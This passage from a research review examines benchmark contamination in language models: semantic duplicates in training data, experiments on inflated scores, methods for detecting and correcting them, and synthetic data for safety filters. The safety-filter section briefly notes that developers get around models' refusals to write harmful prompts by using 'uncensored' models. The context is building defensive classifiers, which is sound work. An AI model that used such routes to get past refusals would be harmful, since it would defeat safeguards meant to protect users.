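The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could look for semantic duplicates directly. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the first and largest stage of training, plus all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted each passage and each benchmark item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two such lists, $u$ and $v$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

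$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two passages can be close in topic without posing the same problem, so the researchers used the cosine only to select candidates. For each programming problem and each of five training datasets, they took up to 100 of the closest passages and used one of Google's Gemini models to judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first had flagged. The share of candidates that were true duplicates rose from near zero at the lowest similarities to between 60% and 85% at similarities above 0.8.

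| Benchmark | Kind of item | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python functions | Semantic duplicates of every item |
| CodeForces | Competition programming | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of items |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of items, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | None |

The ZebraLogic copies surprised the researchers because the Olmo team reports a score on that benchmark. At least 70% of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger had an exact copy. All the copies were in the data for the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first rise to better reasoning and think the copies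 probably caused the second, but this is a guess, since reinforcement learning might have raised the score without them.

They call their figures for semantic duplicates lower bounds because the judge misses some, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem contains the test problem as a special case. But false positives inflate the figures, and the headline statistic is sensitive to them because one accepted candidate is enough to count a problem as duplicated. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted as many as 5.5% of non-duplicates in some categories. If it accepted only 1%, 63% of problems with no real duplicates would still have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates.

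The second judge must have removed many of these errors, but it only had to decide whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than the paper's definition. For CodeForces, a safer figure is the 28.4% of problems whose closest match is a duplicate. The objection hardly matters for MBPP, because about 90% of items have a duplicate as their closest match.

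### What decontamination removes

Developers usually decontaminate training data by searching for shared text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published procedures on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Procedure | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
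| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All procedures tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The test is harsher than it looks because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which probably removed many of the duplicates that a text search can catch. The same procedures would remove a larger share from an unfiltered corpus. The result still matters to anyone using the filtered data, since models train on the duplicates that remain.

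Some developers have begun to filter by meaning. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure that selects candidates by shared text and embedding similarity, then uses a language model to verify each one. The procedure checked the data for the later stages of training against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples. These made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. Niklaus and colleagues also reported a low share of flagged documents, which could likewise match a much larger share of benchmark questions.

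### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) into halves. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, which they call the seen items, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. They also paired each benchmark with a control benchmark from a related field: detective stories for MuSR, school science questions for ZebraLogic, and a different set of Python problems for MBPP.

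The semantic duplicates were synthetic. For MuSR, GPT-4 wrote new stories from the hidden plan of facts behind each original mystery. For ZebraLogic, language models reworded the clues or replaced the puzzle's categories (colours with shapes, for example), and a program shuffled the clues. For MBPP, Claude wrote different Python solutions to the same tasks. The researchers also trained the model on the passages in Olmo's corpus that were most similar to the benchmark items but did not duplicate them.

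| Benchmark and training data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories from the same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Closest non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic**, no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
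| Reworded, shuffled, new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Closest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP**, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New solutions to the same tasks | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Closest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR gives the clearest case of what the researchers call shallow generalization. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether the model had trained on exact copies or on new stories, but didn't change on the control benchmark, TrueDetective. However, TrueDetective was far too hard for Olmo 3, which scored 28% where guessing gives about 24%, so a moderate gain in the ability to solve mysteries might not have shown up in its score.

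The ZebraLogic results mostly contradict the pattern. Exact copies helped, but reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and puzzles with all three changes lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test format. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, including many of the supposedly unseen items, which further weakens the experiment.

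Training on the new solutions raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP and by 11.7 points on the control, HumanEval, so the Inflation Score would be negative. The model seems to have improved at writing short Python functions in general, perhaps partly because the prompt that produced the solutions required an original, insightful comment above every line of code. Training on exact copies instead raised accuracy on seen items by 16.6 points and lowered it on HumanEval by 6.1. Both tests are small, so neither the 7.2-point gain nor the 6.1-point fall, taken separately, is clearly distinguishable from chance, though the 11.7-point gain probably is.

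HumanEval, the only control that improved, was also the only one that both resembled its benchmark and was not too hard for the model. The control for ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, tests science knowledge. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that an unchanged score on such controls is only weak evidence against transfer. Their experiments show convincingly that duplicates of some benchmark items can raise scores on others, but are less convincing on whether the gain is limited to that benchmark.

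Factory-GSM supplies some of the missing evidence, and it also complicates the idea of a semantic duplicate. A rewritten problem with the same solution structure is a semantic duplicate of the original, so by definition learning to solve one should be enough to solve the other. That definition assumes a competent solver, and a model may transfer less. Thankaraj and colleagues found that learning one version did not reliably enable their benchmaxxed models to solve the other, and Olmo 3 gained almost nothing on ZebraLogic from reworded puzzles.

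### Why an unseen half does not expose inflation

Testing on unseen items is the standard protection against memorization. If a model has only memorized the answers to the half of a benchmark it has seen, its accuracy on the unseen half will not change. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems gave roughly that result, with 63.0% accuracy on the seen half and 48.8% on the unseen half. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for small models, with at most 344 million parameters, whose training text included copies of the MATH test set. The paper found that their gains came from superficial memorization, not generalization.

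A random split doesn't protect against inflated scores when the model learns something that all the items share, because both halves have the same authors, format and patterns. Every MuSR murder mystery in these experiments has two suspects, and a program builds its story from a plan that covers means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to check those three facts for each suspect will do better on every mystery in the collection, including those it hasn't seen. It may be no better at a detective story by a human writer, who can hide the motive or add a third suspect.

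The Inflation Score depends heavily on the choice of held-out set. With the unseen half of MuSR, the new stories would produce a score of about zero, because both halves rose by 20 points. With TrueDetective, the score would be about 19, but that figure is not very reliable because the model is close to guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

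The same problem weakens audits like that of Udandarao and colleagues, which compare accuracy with and without the flagged items. If a few duplicates raise accuracy on the whole benchmark, the two accuracy figures will differ little.

### Inflation at a realistic dose

In those experiments the model trained on little besides duplicates, whereas in a real training run they are mixed with far more data. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often duplicates occur naturally. Of the 0.1% of training passages closest to a test item, about 40% were true duplicates, or about 4 duplicates of that item per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001).

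They then trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version of the training set, they replaced 500 of these examples with synthetic semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen MuSR items. In a third, they used four exact copies of each item instead. MuSR was suitable because Olmo 3's later training data contained no duplicates of it, so the researchers controlled how many the models saw. The table compares each model's accuracy after ten passes through the data with its accuracy when trained on the clean set. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

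| Model | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half | Exact copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +11.7 |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on unseen items were statistically significant in all three models. An earlier version of the work, *soft contamination*, reported gains of 13 to 19 points.

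The Qwen results are more reliable than the Olmo result. Halfway through training, Olmo's clean and contaminated versions did equally well on unseen items. The clean version then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, and that decline accounts for more than half of the final difference between the versions. The Qwen models also improved when trained on clean data, so their contaminated versions outscored a baseline that had itself risen. Qwen3-8B also improved modestly on the control benchmark, which suggests that not all of its gain was inflation.

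It is debatable whether this much duplication is realistic. Four in 10,000 is the rate for one item, so duplicating 125 items at once devotes 5% of the training set to a single benchmark. If the rate held for all 257 tasks in the MBPP test set, duplicates of MBPP alone would fill about a tenth of the training data, unless many examples duplicate several tasks. Heavy overlap is plausible for short Python exercises, which are common, but not for two-suspect murder mysteries, and Olmo's corpus had none. Training for ten passes also shows the model duplicates of each item 40 times.

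The stage of training may matter too. *The Contamination Paradox* tries to explain why leaked test items have large effects in some experiments and almost none in others. It cites Bordt and colleagues, who found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are common among leading developers and are trained on far more text than their size would require. The MuSR duplicates were in a small set used at the end of training, when a model has little chance to forget them.

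Spiesberger and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in leading developers' models than in Olmo 3, because those developers train on much larger collections and many now deliberately use models to rephrase large amounts of existing text. The developers keep their data secret, so this expectation is untested. The researchers also describe benchmark gains as confounded and partly shallow, but warn against reading their results as proof that the gains are illusory.

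### Gains from text that resembles no benchmark

Generated data can also raise a benchmark score when nobody designed it for a benchmark. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generate text when given only the marker that opens a document. They removed any text that shared an 8-gram with a test item, then trained the same model on about 5 million tokens of its own output. Accuracy rose on several benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and code. On GSM8K, training on the most random generated text raised accuracy sharply at first, but accuracy then fell back towards its starting level. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not improve accuracy on GSM8K.

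To check whether hidden resemblance to GSM8K explained the gain, they split the most random text into two parts, according to whether a passage's highest cosine similarity to any GSM8K question was above or below 0.35. They measured similarity with the embedding model that Spiesberger and colleagues used. Models trained on the two parts followed nearly identical curves.

This comparison covers a different range of similarity from the contamination studies, so it doesn't contradict them. In Olmo's corpus, true duplicates became common only at much higher similarity scores. The closest match to any MuSR item scored about 0.4, and a manual search found nothing there that resembled a MuSR problem. Alemohammad and colleagues say that unrelated texts often score 0.35 or more, so they were comparing text unrelated to GSM8K with text mostly unrelated to it, and they found no difference. That rules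 out accidental imitation of GSM8K as the cause of this particular gain, but it doesn't show what thousands of GSM8K-style word problems would have done.

Their explanation is that the model already had abilities it seldom showed, and that training on its own output brought them out. This fits the data processing inequality, since the model received no outside information. The best source of training text also depended on the student model. For the small Qwen model, its own text worked best, followed by text from a larger model of the same generation. Text from a newer and more capable Qwen model worked less well, and text from a Llama model was the least useful and often harmful. A small Llama model trained on its own output gained nothing on GSM8K.

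Contamination could explain part of the surfaced ability. If Qwen2.5 had trained on GSM8K questions or close imitations before Alemohammad and colleagues obtained it, training on its own text might restore what it had learned from them, even if that text reproduced none of them. Removing shared 8-grams from the output wouldn't prevent this. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains, though, because they extended to common-sense questions and code.

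Thankaraj and colleagues find that benchmark-adjacent data inflate scores even without duplicates, while Spiesberger and colleagues find that the closest non-duplicates barely help. Most of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "close". The passages in Olmo's corpus nearest to a MuSR mystery weren't mysteries of that type, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested similarity of topic, whereas Thankaraj and colleagues used data that imitate the benchmark itself. MBPP allows the fairest comparison, because its nearest non-duplicates probably include many ordinary Python exercises. These raised accuracy by 2.4 points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true gain could be moderate. An experiment that generated thousands of new MBPP-style tasks, removed every duplicate and tested on both MBPP and HumanEval would nearly settle the question.

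### The case for bringing common tasks into training

Spiesberger and colleagues raise what they call a fundamental objection to their own project, which is that developers don't need to aim for models that cope with unfamiliar problems, because they can add every common task to the training data. Little of what users ask would then be unfamiliar. If language models are useful in practice, perhaps it doesn't matter that their generalization is shallow. On this view, a corpus with a duplicate of every MBPP task is a success, because people do ask for functions that flatten nested lists.

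They accept the objection but reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because a benchmark score normally rests on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They add that filling the gaps between familiar examples, however well a model does it, may not be equivalent in practice to handling something new. A model trained on every current tax form might complete all of them perfectly and still fail when the government changes the rules.

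The objection is also much stronger for some benchmarks than for others. People need short Python functions, so practice in writing them has value even if it inflates the score as a measure of general programming ability. Hardly anyone needs a computer to solve the program-written, two-suspect murder mysteries in MuSR. That benchmark exists only as a proxy for reasoning about long texts, so a 20-point gain confined to MuSR would be worth almost nothing to a user.

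## Tests of the methods for detecting and correcting inflated scores

Someone checking a benchmark score for inflation may have access to the training data, to the model and the probabilities it gives each word, or only to the model's answers. Outsiders usually have only the answers. Researchers have tested detection methods for each case, mostly on models whose training they controlled or could look up.

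### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can count shared runs of words, compare embeddings, or ask a language model whether two problems are equivalent. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) compared such methods on synthetic data made to resemble 450 items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The data contained exact copies, paraphrases by GPT-4, new problems on the same topics, and new problems with the benchmark's style of reasoning. Three researchers labelled which examples counted as contaminated. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

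| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Same topics | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-grams | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Min-K% (model's word probabilities) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.49 | – |
| Embeddings plus GPT-4 as judge | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.55 | – |
| Mehta's four-level framework | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The framework's first level is Min-K%, which measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words of a test item, since a model that has trained on a text rarely assigns a very low probability to any of its words. The second level looks for training examples that cluster around benchmark items in embedding space. The third compares the steps of worked solutions, and the fourth measures how far accuracy drops when GPT-4 paraphrases the test.

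The last two columns of the table cover benchmark-adjacent data, which most methods barely detect. The framework detects it better, but the evidence is limited. Mehta highlights an improvement of 26.5% over plain embedding similarity, but the gain over the stronger baseline, which uses GPT-4 as judge, is about 20 points.

F1 scores from a small test are also a poor guide to performance on a real corpus, where contaminated examples are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of contaminated examples and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If half the examples are contaminated, 98% of its flags will be correct, but if only one in 1,000 is contaminated, that share falls to 4%.

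### Reading the model's probabilities

An auditor without access to the training data can look for signs that a benchmark is unusually predictable to a model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that do this on models with known training data.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the benchmark with similar text that the model was not trained on. It combines several weak measures of how predictable text is to the model and tests whether the benchmark as a whole looks more like training data than the comparison text does.

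Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no text unseen by the audited model. It trains a small generator on part of the benchmark and uses it to write new endings for the rest. It then compares two classifiers for telling real endings from generated ones, the first using only the text and the second also using the audited model's probabilities. If the second is more accurate, the audited model was probably trained on the real endings.

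CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each item. This usually makes an item the model hasn't seen easier to predict, but it helps less, or even hurts, if the model has memorized the dataset. CoDeC measures the share of items that become harder to predict, and a share above 0.8 counts as evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

The table shows how many verdicts were correct. The last row, calculated from the published counts, is for an auditor who always answers "not trained on this".

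| Method | Pythia models, general text | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | – | – |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 |
| Always "not trained on this" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 | 51 of 66 |

In total, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Always answering "no" would have been correct about 220 times, so the verdicts were less accurate overall than a fixed answer that is useless to an auditor.

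Each method failed for a different reason. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly identified the training splits of MMLU and the reading test DROP as part of OLMo 2's training data. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the training and test splits differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the error. CoDeC flagged every set of general text as training data for the Pythia models, including sets they had not trained on.

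Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator, and the endings it wrote were easy to recognize from the text alone. With a generator trained on nearly the full collection, correct verdicts on the general text rose from 12 to 23 of 32, but benchmarks are rarely large enough to train such a generator. The study used default settings throughout, and careful tuning might improve the results.

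These methods test whether a model trained on particular text, not whether its score is inflated. If a developer had trained a model on 100,000 imitations of GSM8K and none of its questions, even a perfect test for training on those questions would correctly give a negative result, however inflated the score.

### ConStat: comparing a model with its peers

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as artificially high benchmark performance that doesn't generalize, regardless of what the model trained on. By this definition, a model that trained on every test item but gained nothing from it would not be contaminated. The definition could also cover a model that a developer selected because it happened to score well on the benchmark.

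ConStat needs only scores, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a reference test of the same ability and a set of reference models. The paper uses 20 models from well-known developers, plus one that guesses at random.
2. All the models take both tests. The auditor fits a smooth curve, $H$, that converts a score on the reference test into the score that the reference models' results would predict on the original benchmark. This corrects for one test being harder than the other.
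3. The auditor calculates how far the suspect model $M$ exceeds its prediction, where $S_D$ is its score on the benchmark and $S_{\text{ref}}$ its score on the reference test:

$$\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{\text{ref}}(M)\big)$$

4. The auditor repeats the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and questions, to see whether chance could explain the difference.

In the paper's illustration, a model's score of 60% on the reference test predicts a score of 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

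The reference test determines what ConStat can find. If the reference test is a paraphrase of the benchmark, ConStat detects memorized wording. If it consists of new questions in the same style, ConStat detects gains limited to the particular questions. If it is a different benchmark for the same ability, ConStat detects gains limited to the original benchmark, which is the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

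To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated 61 models. With paraphrases as the reference, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions as the reference, it detected 98.4% of all 61, including those trained on paraphrases. The best rival methods detected 84.8% and 70.5%, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned them on clean data that a real auditor wouldn't have. ConStat's estimates of the score inflation closely followed the true values. However, these detection rates come only from contaminated models, so they don't show how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean one.

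Comparing a model's scores on two tests could make one score look inflated when it isn't. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics test. Models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K, but in this set-up they had to choose among options immediately on MathQA. The researchers suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason step by step, did badly on MathQA because it couldn't write out the steps.

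ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them had gained 10 points by training on imitations of GSM8K, the curve would shift as if GSM8K were an easier test, and a new model with the same gain would look normal. The researchers look for contaminated reference models by testing each against the others, but this can't detect a gain they all share.

Synthetic reference questions that imitate a benchmark can also fail to reveal inflated scores. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 new questions per benchmark from a few examples, and developers make training data that resembles a benchmark in the same way. A model trained on such data could do well on both the benchmark and the reference questions, so there would be no gap between the two scores to detect.

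### CleanScore: how much a paraphrase misses

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much inflation an auditor can detect by comparing a question with its paraphrases. Their audit creates two paraphrases of each benchmark question, keeping the same numbers, facts and answer, and subtracts the model's average accuracy on the paraphrases from its accuracy on the originals.

The difference $\Delta$ has two parts:

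$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

Here $\tau$ is the advantage from having trained on the public wording, and $b$ is the gap that rewriting would cause even without that training, perhaps because the new wording is clumsier. $b$ can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of ConStat's data, in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. Mehta's framework treats an 18-point drop on paraphrased MMLU questions as a sign of strong contamination, but without a control, rewriting alone could explain such a drop.

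CleanScore estimates $b$ from a private bank of questions that no model has trained on and that the auditors rewrite in the same way as the benchmark. In the main analysis, they allow the effect of rewriting to differ by up to 2 points between the benchmark and the private bank.

The audit tested five open models on 200 GSM8K questions and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, and found no clear advantage for the public wording. This is only weak reassurance, because in simulations the full rule for claiming an advantage detected a planted one of 10 points in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. When there was no advantage, the rule falsely claimed one at most 0.4% of the time. It missed so many planted advantages mainly because the private banks had only 40 to 60 questions. Increasing the GSM8K audit to 800 questions and its private bank to 200 raised detection to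 58%.

In the more important test, the researchers deliberately contaminated four small models by training them on 100 GSM8K questions in the public wording. They then compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 others. They repeated the training four times per model.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases (points) | Gap visible to the audit (points) |
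|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the gain carried over to paraphrases, so subtracting the paraphrase score from the original score hid that part of the gain. The uncertainty is wide, from 50% to 113%. StableLM gained slightly more on the paraphrases than on the wording it had trained on, so the audit would have shown nothing suspicious.

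The effect may differ in size for large models or accidental leaks. OLMo's figures are also partly an artefact. In one run, training lowered its accuracy on the untouched questions by 34 points, and much of its apparent gain on the other questions came from avoiding such a fall.

ConStat compared models' GSM8K scores with their scores on paraphrased questions and on new ones. Among models whose scores the paraphrase comparison flagged as inflated, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with the new questions, so the paraphrases revealed less than half of it.

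An audit that rewords ARC questions but keeps the answer options can miss a leak almost completely. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on questions with their correct answers, which raised accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 on the reworded questions. The memorized answers still worked because the options had not changed. When the researchers reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained.

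### Rewriting a contaminated benchmark

Developers sometimes rewrite a benchmark to correct inflated scores. This shouldn't work very well if memorized knowledge survives a paraphrase. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 rewriting strategies with ten models and up to five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The strategies included synonyms, typing errors, translation, extra answer options and new questions based on the old ones.

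The researchers trained each model on the benchmark, either for one pass mixed with 20,000 other examples or for three passes with no other data. They then calculated two scores. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and rewritten versions. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

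No strategy that preserved the questions' meaning improved resistance significantly on every benchmark. Translating RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, into Chinese raised resistance from 0.71 to 0.97 after the milder contamination. The same translation made almost no difference on GSM8K (0.744, against 0.748 for the original wording). Generating new questions gave higher resistance (0.91 to 0.98) on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried it, but fidelity fell to between 0.66 and 0.77.

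Heavily rewriting a question can also make its original answer wrong. For example, the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question about the age at which you can vote is that it depends on the country. One rewriting strategy added a preamble about democracy in the United States, so that answer was no longer correct.

Resistance is an imperfect measure because it counts every changed result as a failure, including changes caused by real learning or by damage during training. Practice on GSM8K questions may well change how a model does arithmetic, and no rewording of the questions would remove that effect. The low resistance scores on GSM8K therefore don't prove that memorized answers still helped models after rewording.

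### Rebuilding TruthfulQA

A more laborious way to correct a score is to write a new test that measures exactly the same thing. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) call such a test a retro-holdout, because it serves as the held-out set that the benchmark's developers never set aside. They made one for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception.

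The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, covers one of TruthfulQA's categories. It leaves out the questions that TruthfulQA's developers selected because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the selection. People wrote all the new questions without help from language models.

To check that the old and new questions were equally hard, Haimes and colleagues tested three models whose training ended before TruthfulQA came out. The models' accuracy on the two sets differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Because these models were weak, the researchers also tried example questions, a more helpful prompt and multiple guesses to improve their performance.

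Three other checks tested whether the new questions resembled the old ones. A classifier trained to tell them apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People shown two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33.3% expected by chance. The questions in the two sets were about equally similar to one another in meaning.

Some of the 20 newer models scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Passing the difficulty check doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard. The check's margin of error was about 8 points for one of the older models, and the check could not have detected a difference that affects only stronger models. A small gap could therefore mean only that the new questions happen to be harder, but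 that is a less likely explanation for a gap of 16 points.

Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers game evaluations when nobody supervises them. But the gap in scores doesn't prove intent, because a model could have learned the public questions from web pages that its developers never checked.

The result matters because developers use TruthfulQA as evidence about honesty. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, describes TruthfulQA as one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy and says developers regularly include it in their technical reports. The paper also warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. A model that has learned the approved answers to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may still repeat others, and a customer cannot tell from the score whether it does.

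A model could also pass by learning how the true answers are phrased. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Training data that imitate the test could teach this pattern without containing any test items. A retro-holdout would probably fail to detect the resulting inflation, because new questions indistinguishable from the old ones are likely to contain the same cues.

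There is some evidence that models haven't relied on such weaknesses so far. TruthfulQA's developers corrected a flaw in the multiple-choice version that could have inflated scores, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models did about equally well on both versions. The developers still recommend the new one, since future models might exploit the flaw.

### Private, refreshed and control benchmarks

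Private tests prevent leaks if whoever runs them keeps the questions secret. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this secrecy makes results harder for others to verify.

One proposal is to publish each question only as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it. A model could answer from those numbers, but developers would have no text to train on. This would work only if there were methods for translating the numbers between models and nobody could easily recover the text.

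A developer who knows the format and subject of a private test can still generate similar questions to train on. Al-Lawati and colleagues would even publish some sample questions as plain text, because the translation methods need them. So although a high score on a private test is good evidence that a model did not memorize the answers, it is weak evidence that the model was not trained on similar questions.

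Refreshed benchmarks replace their questions regularly, so an auditor can test a model on material that appeared after its training ended. Replacing the questions takes continual work and makes scores from different years hard to compare. A drop in scores on recent questions is also less informative than it seems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model can show a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. Practice on a benchmark's template will also help a model with every new edition that follows it.

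Control benchmarks are the best of these options for detecting imitation because they can test the same ability in a different format. The different format also makes a gap in scores harder to interpret, as Phi-2's results on GSM8K and MathQA showed. A control that copies the format is easier to interpret but less able to detect imitation. One example is GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accounts of the GSM1k results differ. Opoku and Banahene report drops of up to 8% for some model families and almost none for others, while Al-Lawati and colleagues give a maximum of 13%.

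New questions are expensive when experts have to write them. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 advanced science questions, cost over $120,000, or about $270 per question. If a model scores around 70% on two tests of that size, the difference between its scores has a margin of error of about 6 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions in both tests, so the control benchmark alone would cost nearly half a million dollars.

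## Safety filters on public and newly written prompts

A safety filter is a text classifier, and its developers often have the fewest examples of the class they most need, as GoEmotions does with grief. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and one harmful request in 100 concerns a particular danger, someone would have to go through 50 million requests to find 500 real examples of that danger.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes this shortage at JPMorgan Chase, where chatbot logs contain many harmless queries but few adversarial ones, which are expensive to label. Real requests are also often private, and they cover the categories of harm unevenly, as in the conversations Yu and colleagues used. A developer can use a generator to decide how many examples each category gets.

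Many language models refuse to write harmful prompts, but developers can get around this. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple used "uncensored" models for the unsafe half of their data in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025).

Correct labels are harder to get. Anyone can check whether a text mentions a vaccine, but whether it gives health advice depends on how the policy defines health advice. If the generator's examples reflect a different definition, the filter will learn that one.

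### BARRED: from a written policy to a filter

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, train a filter from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the policy and the examples and lists the ways in which cases can differ, such as where in a conversation a violation occurs. For each of these it lists many possible values, including unusual ones.
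2. A program picks one value and one label at random. The model writes an example that fits both and lies close to the line between allowed and forbidden, and gives a reason for the label.
3. A second copy of the model, the advocate, argues for the label and never changes its position. Two more copies act as judges and give their own verdicts over up to two rounds. The example passes only if both judges agree with the label.
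4. If it fails, the model rewrites it in response to the judges' objections and submits it again. The program discards an example that keeps failing.
5. Once 1,000 examples have passed, the developers fine-tune a small model on them.

One example, labeled "no health advice", explained how adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, work in flu vaccines. One judge at first classified it as health advice, then changed its verdict because the text didn't recommend anything. In more than 30% of 1,350 debates for another task, the judges' verdicts differed from each other or from the label at some point.

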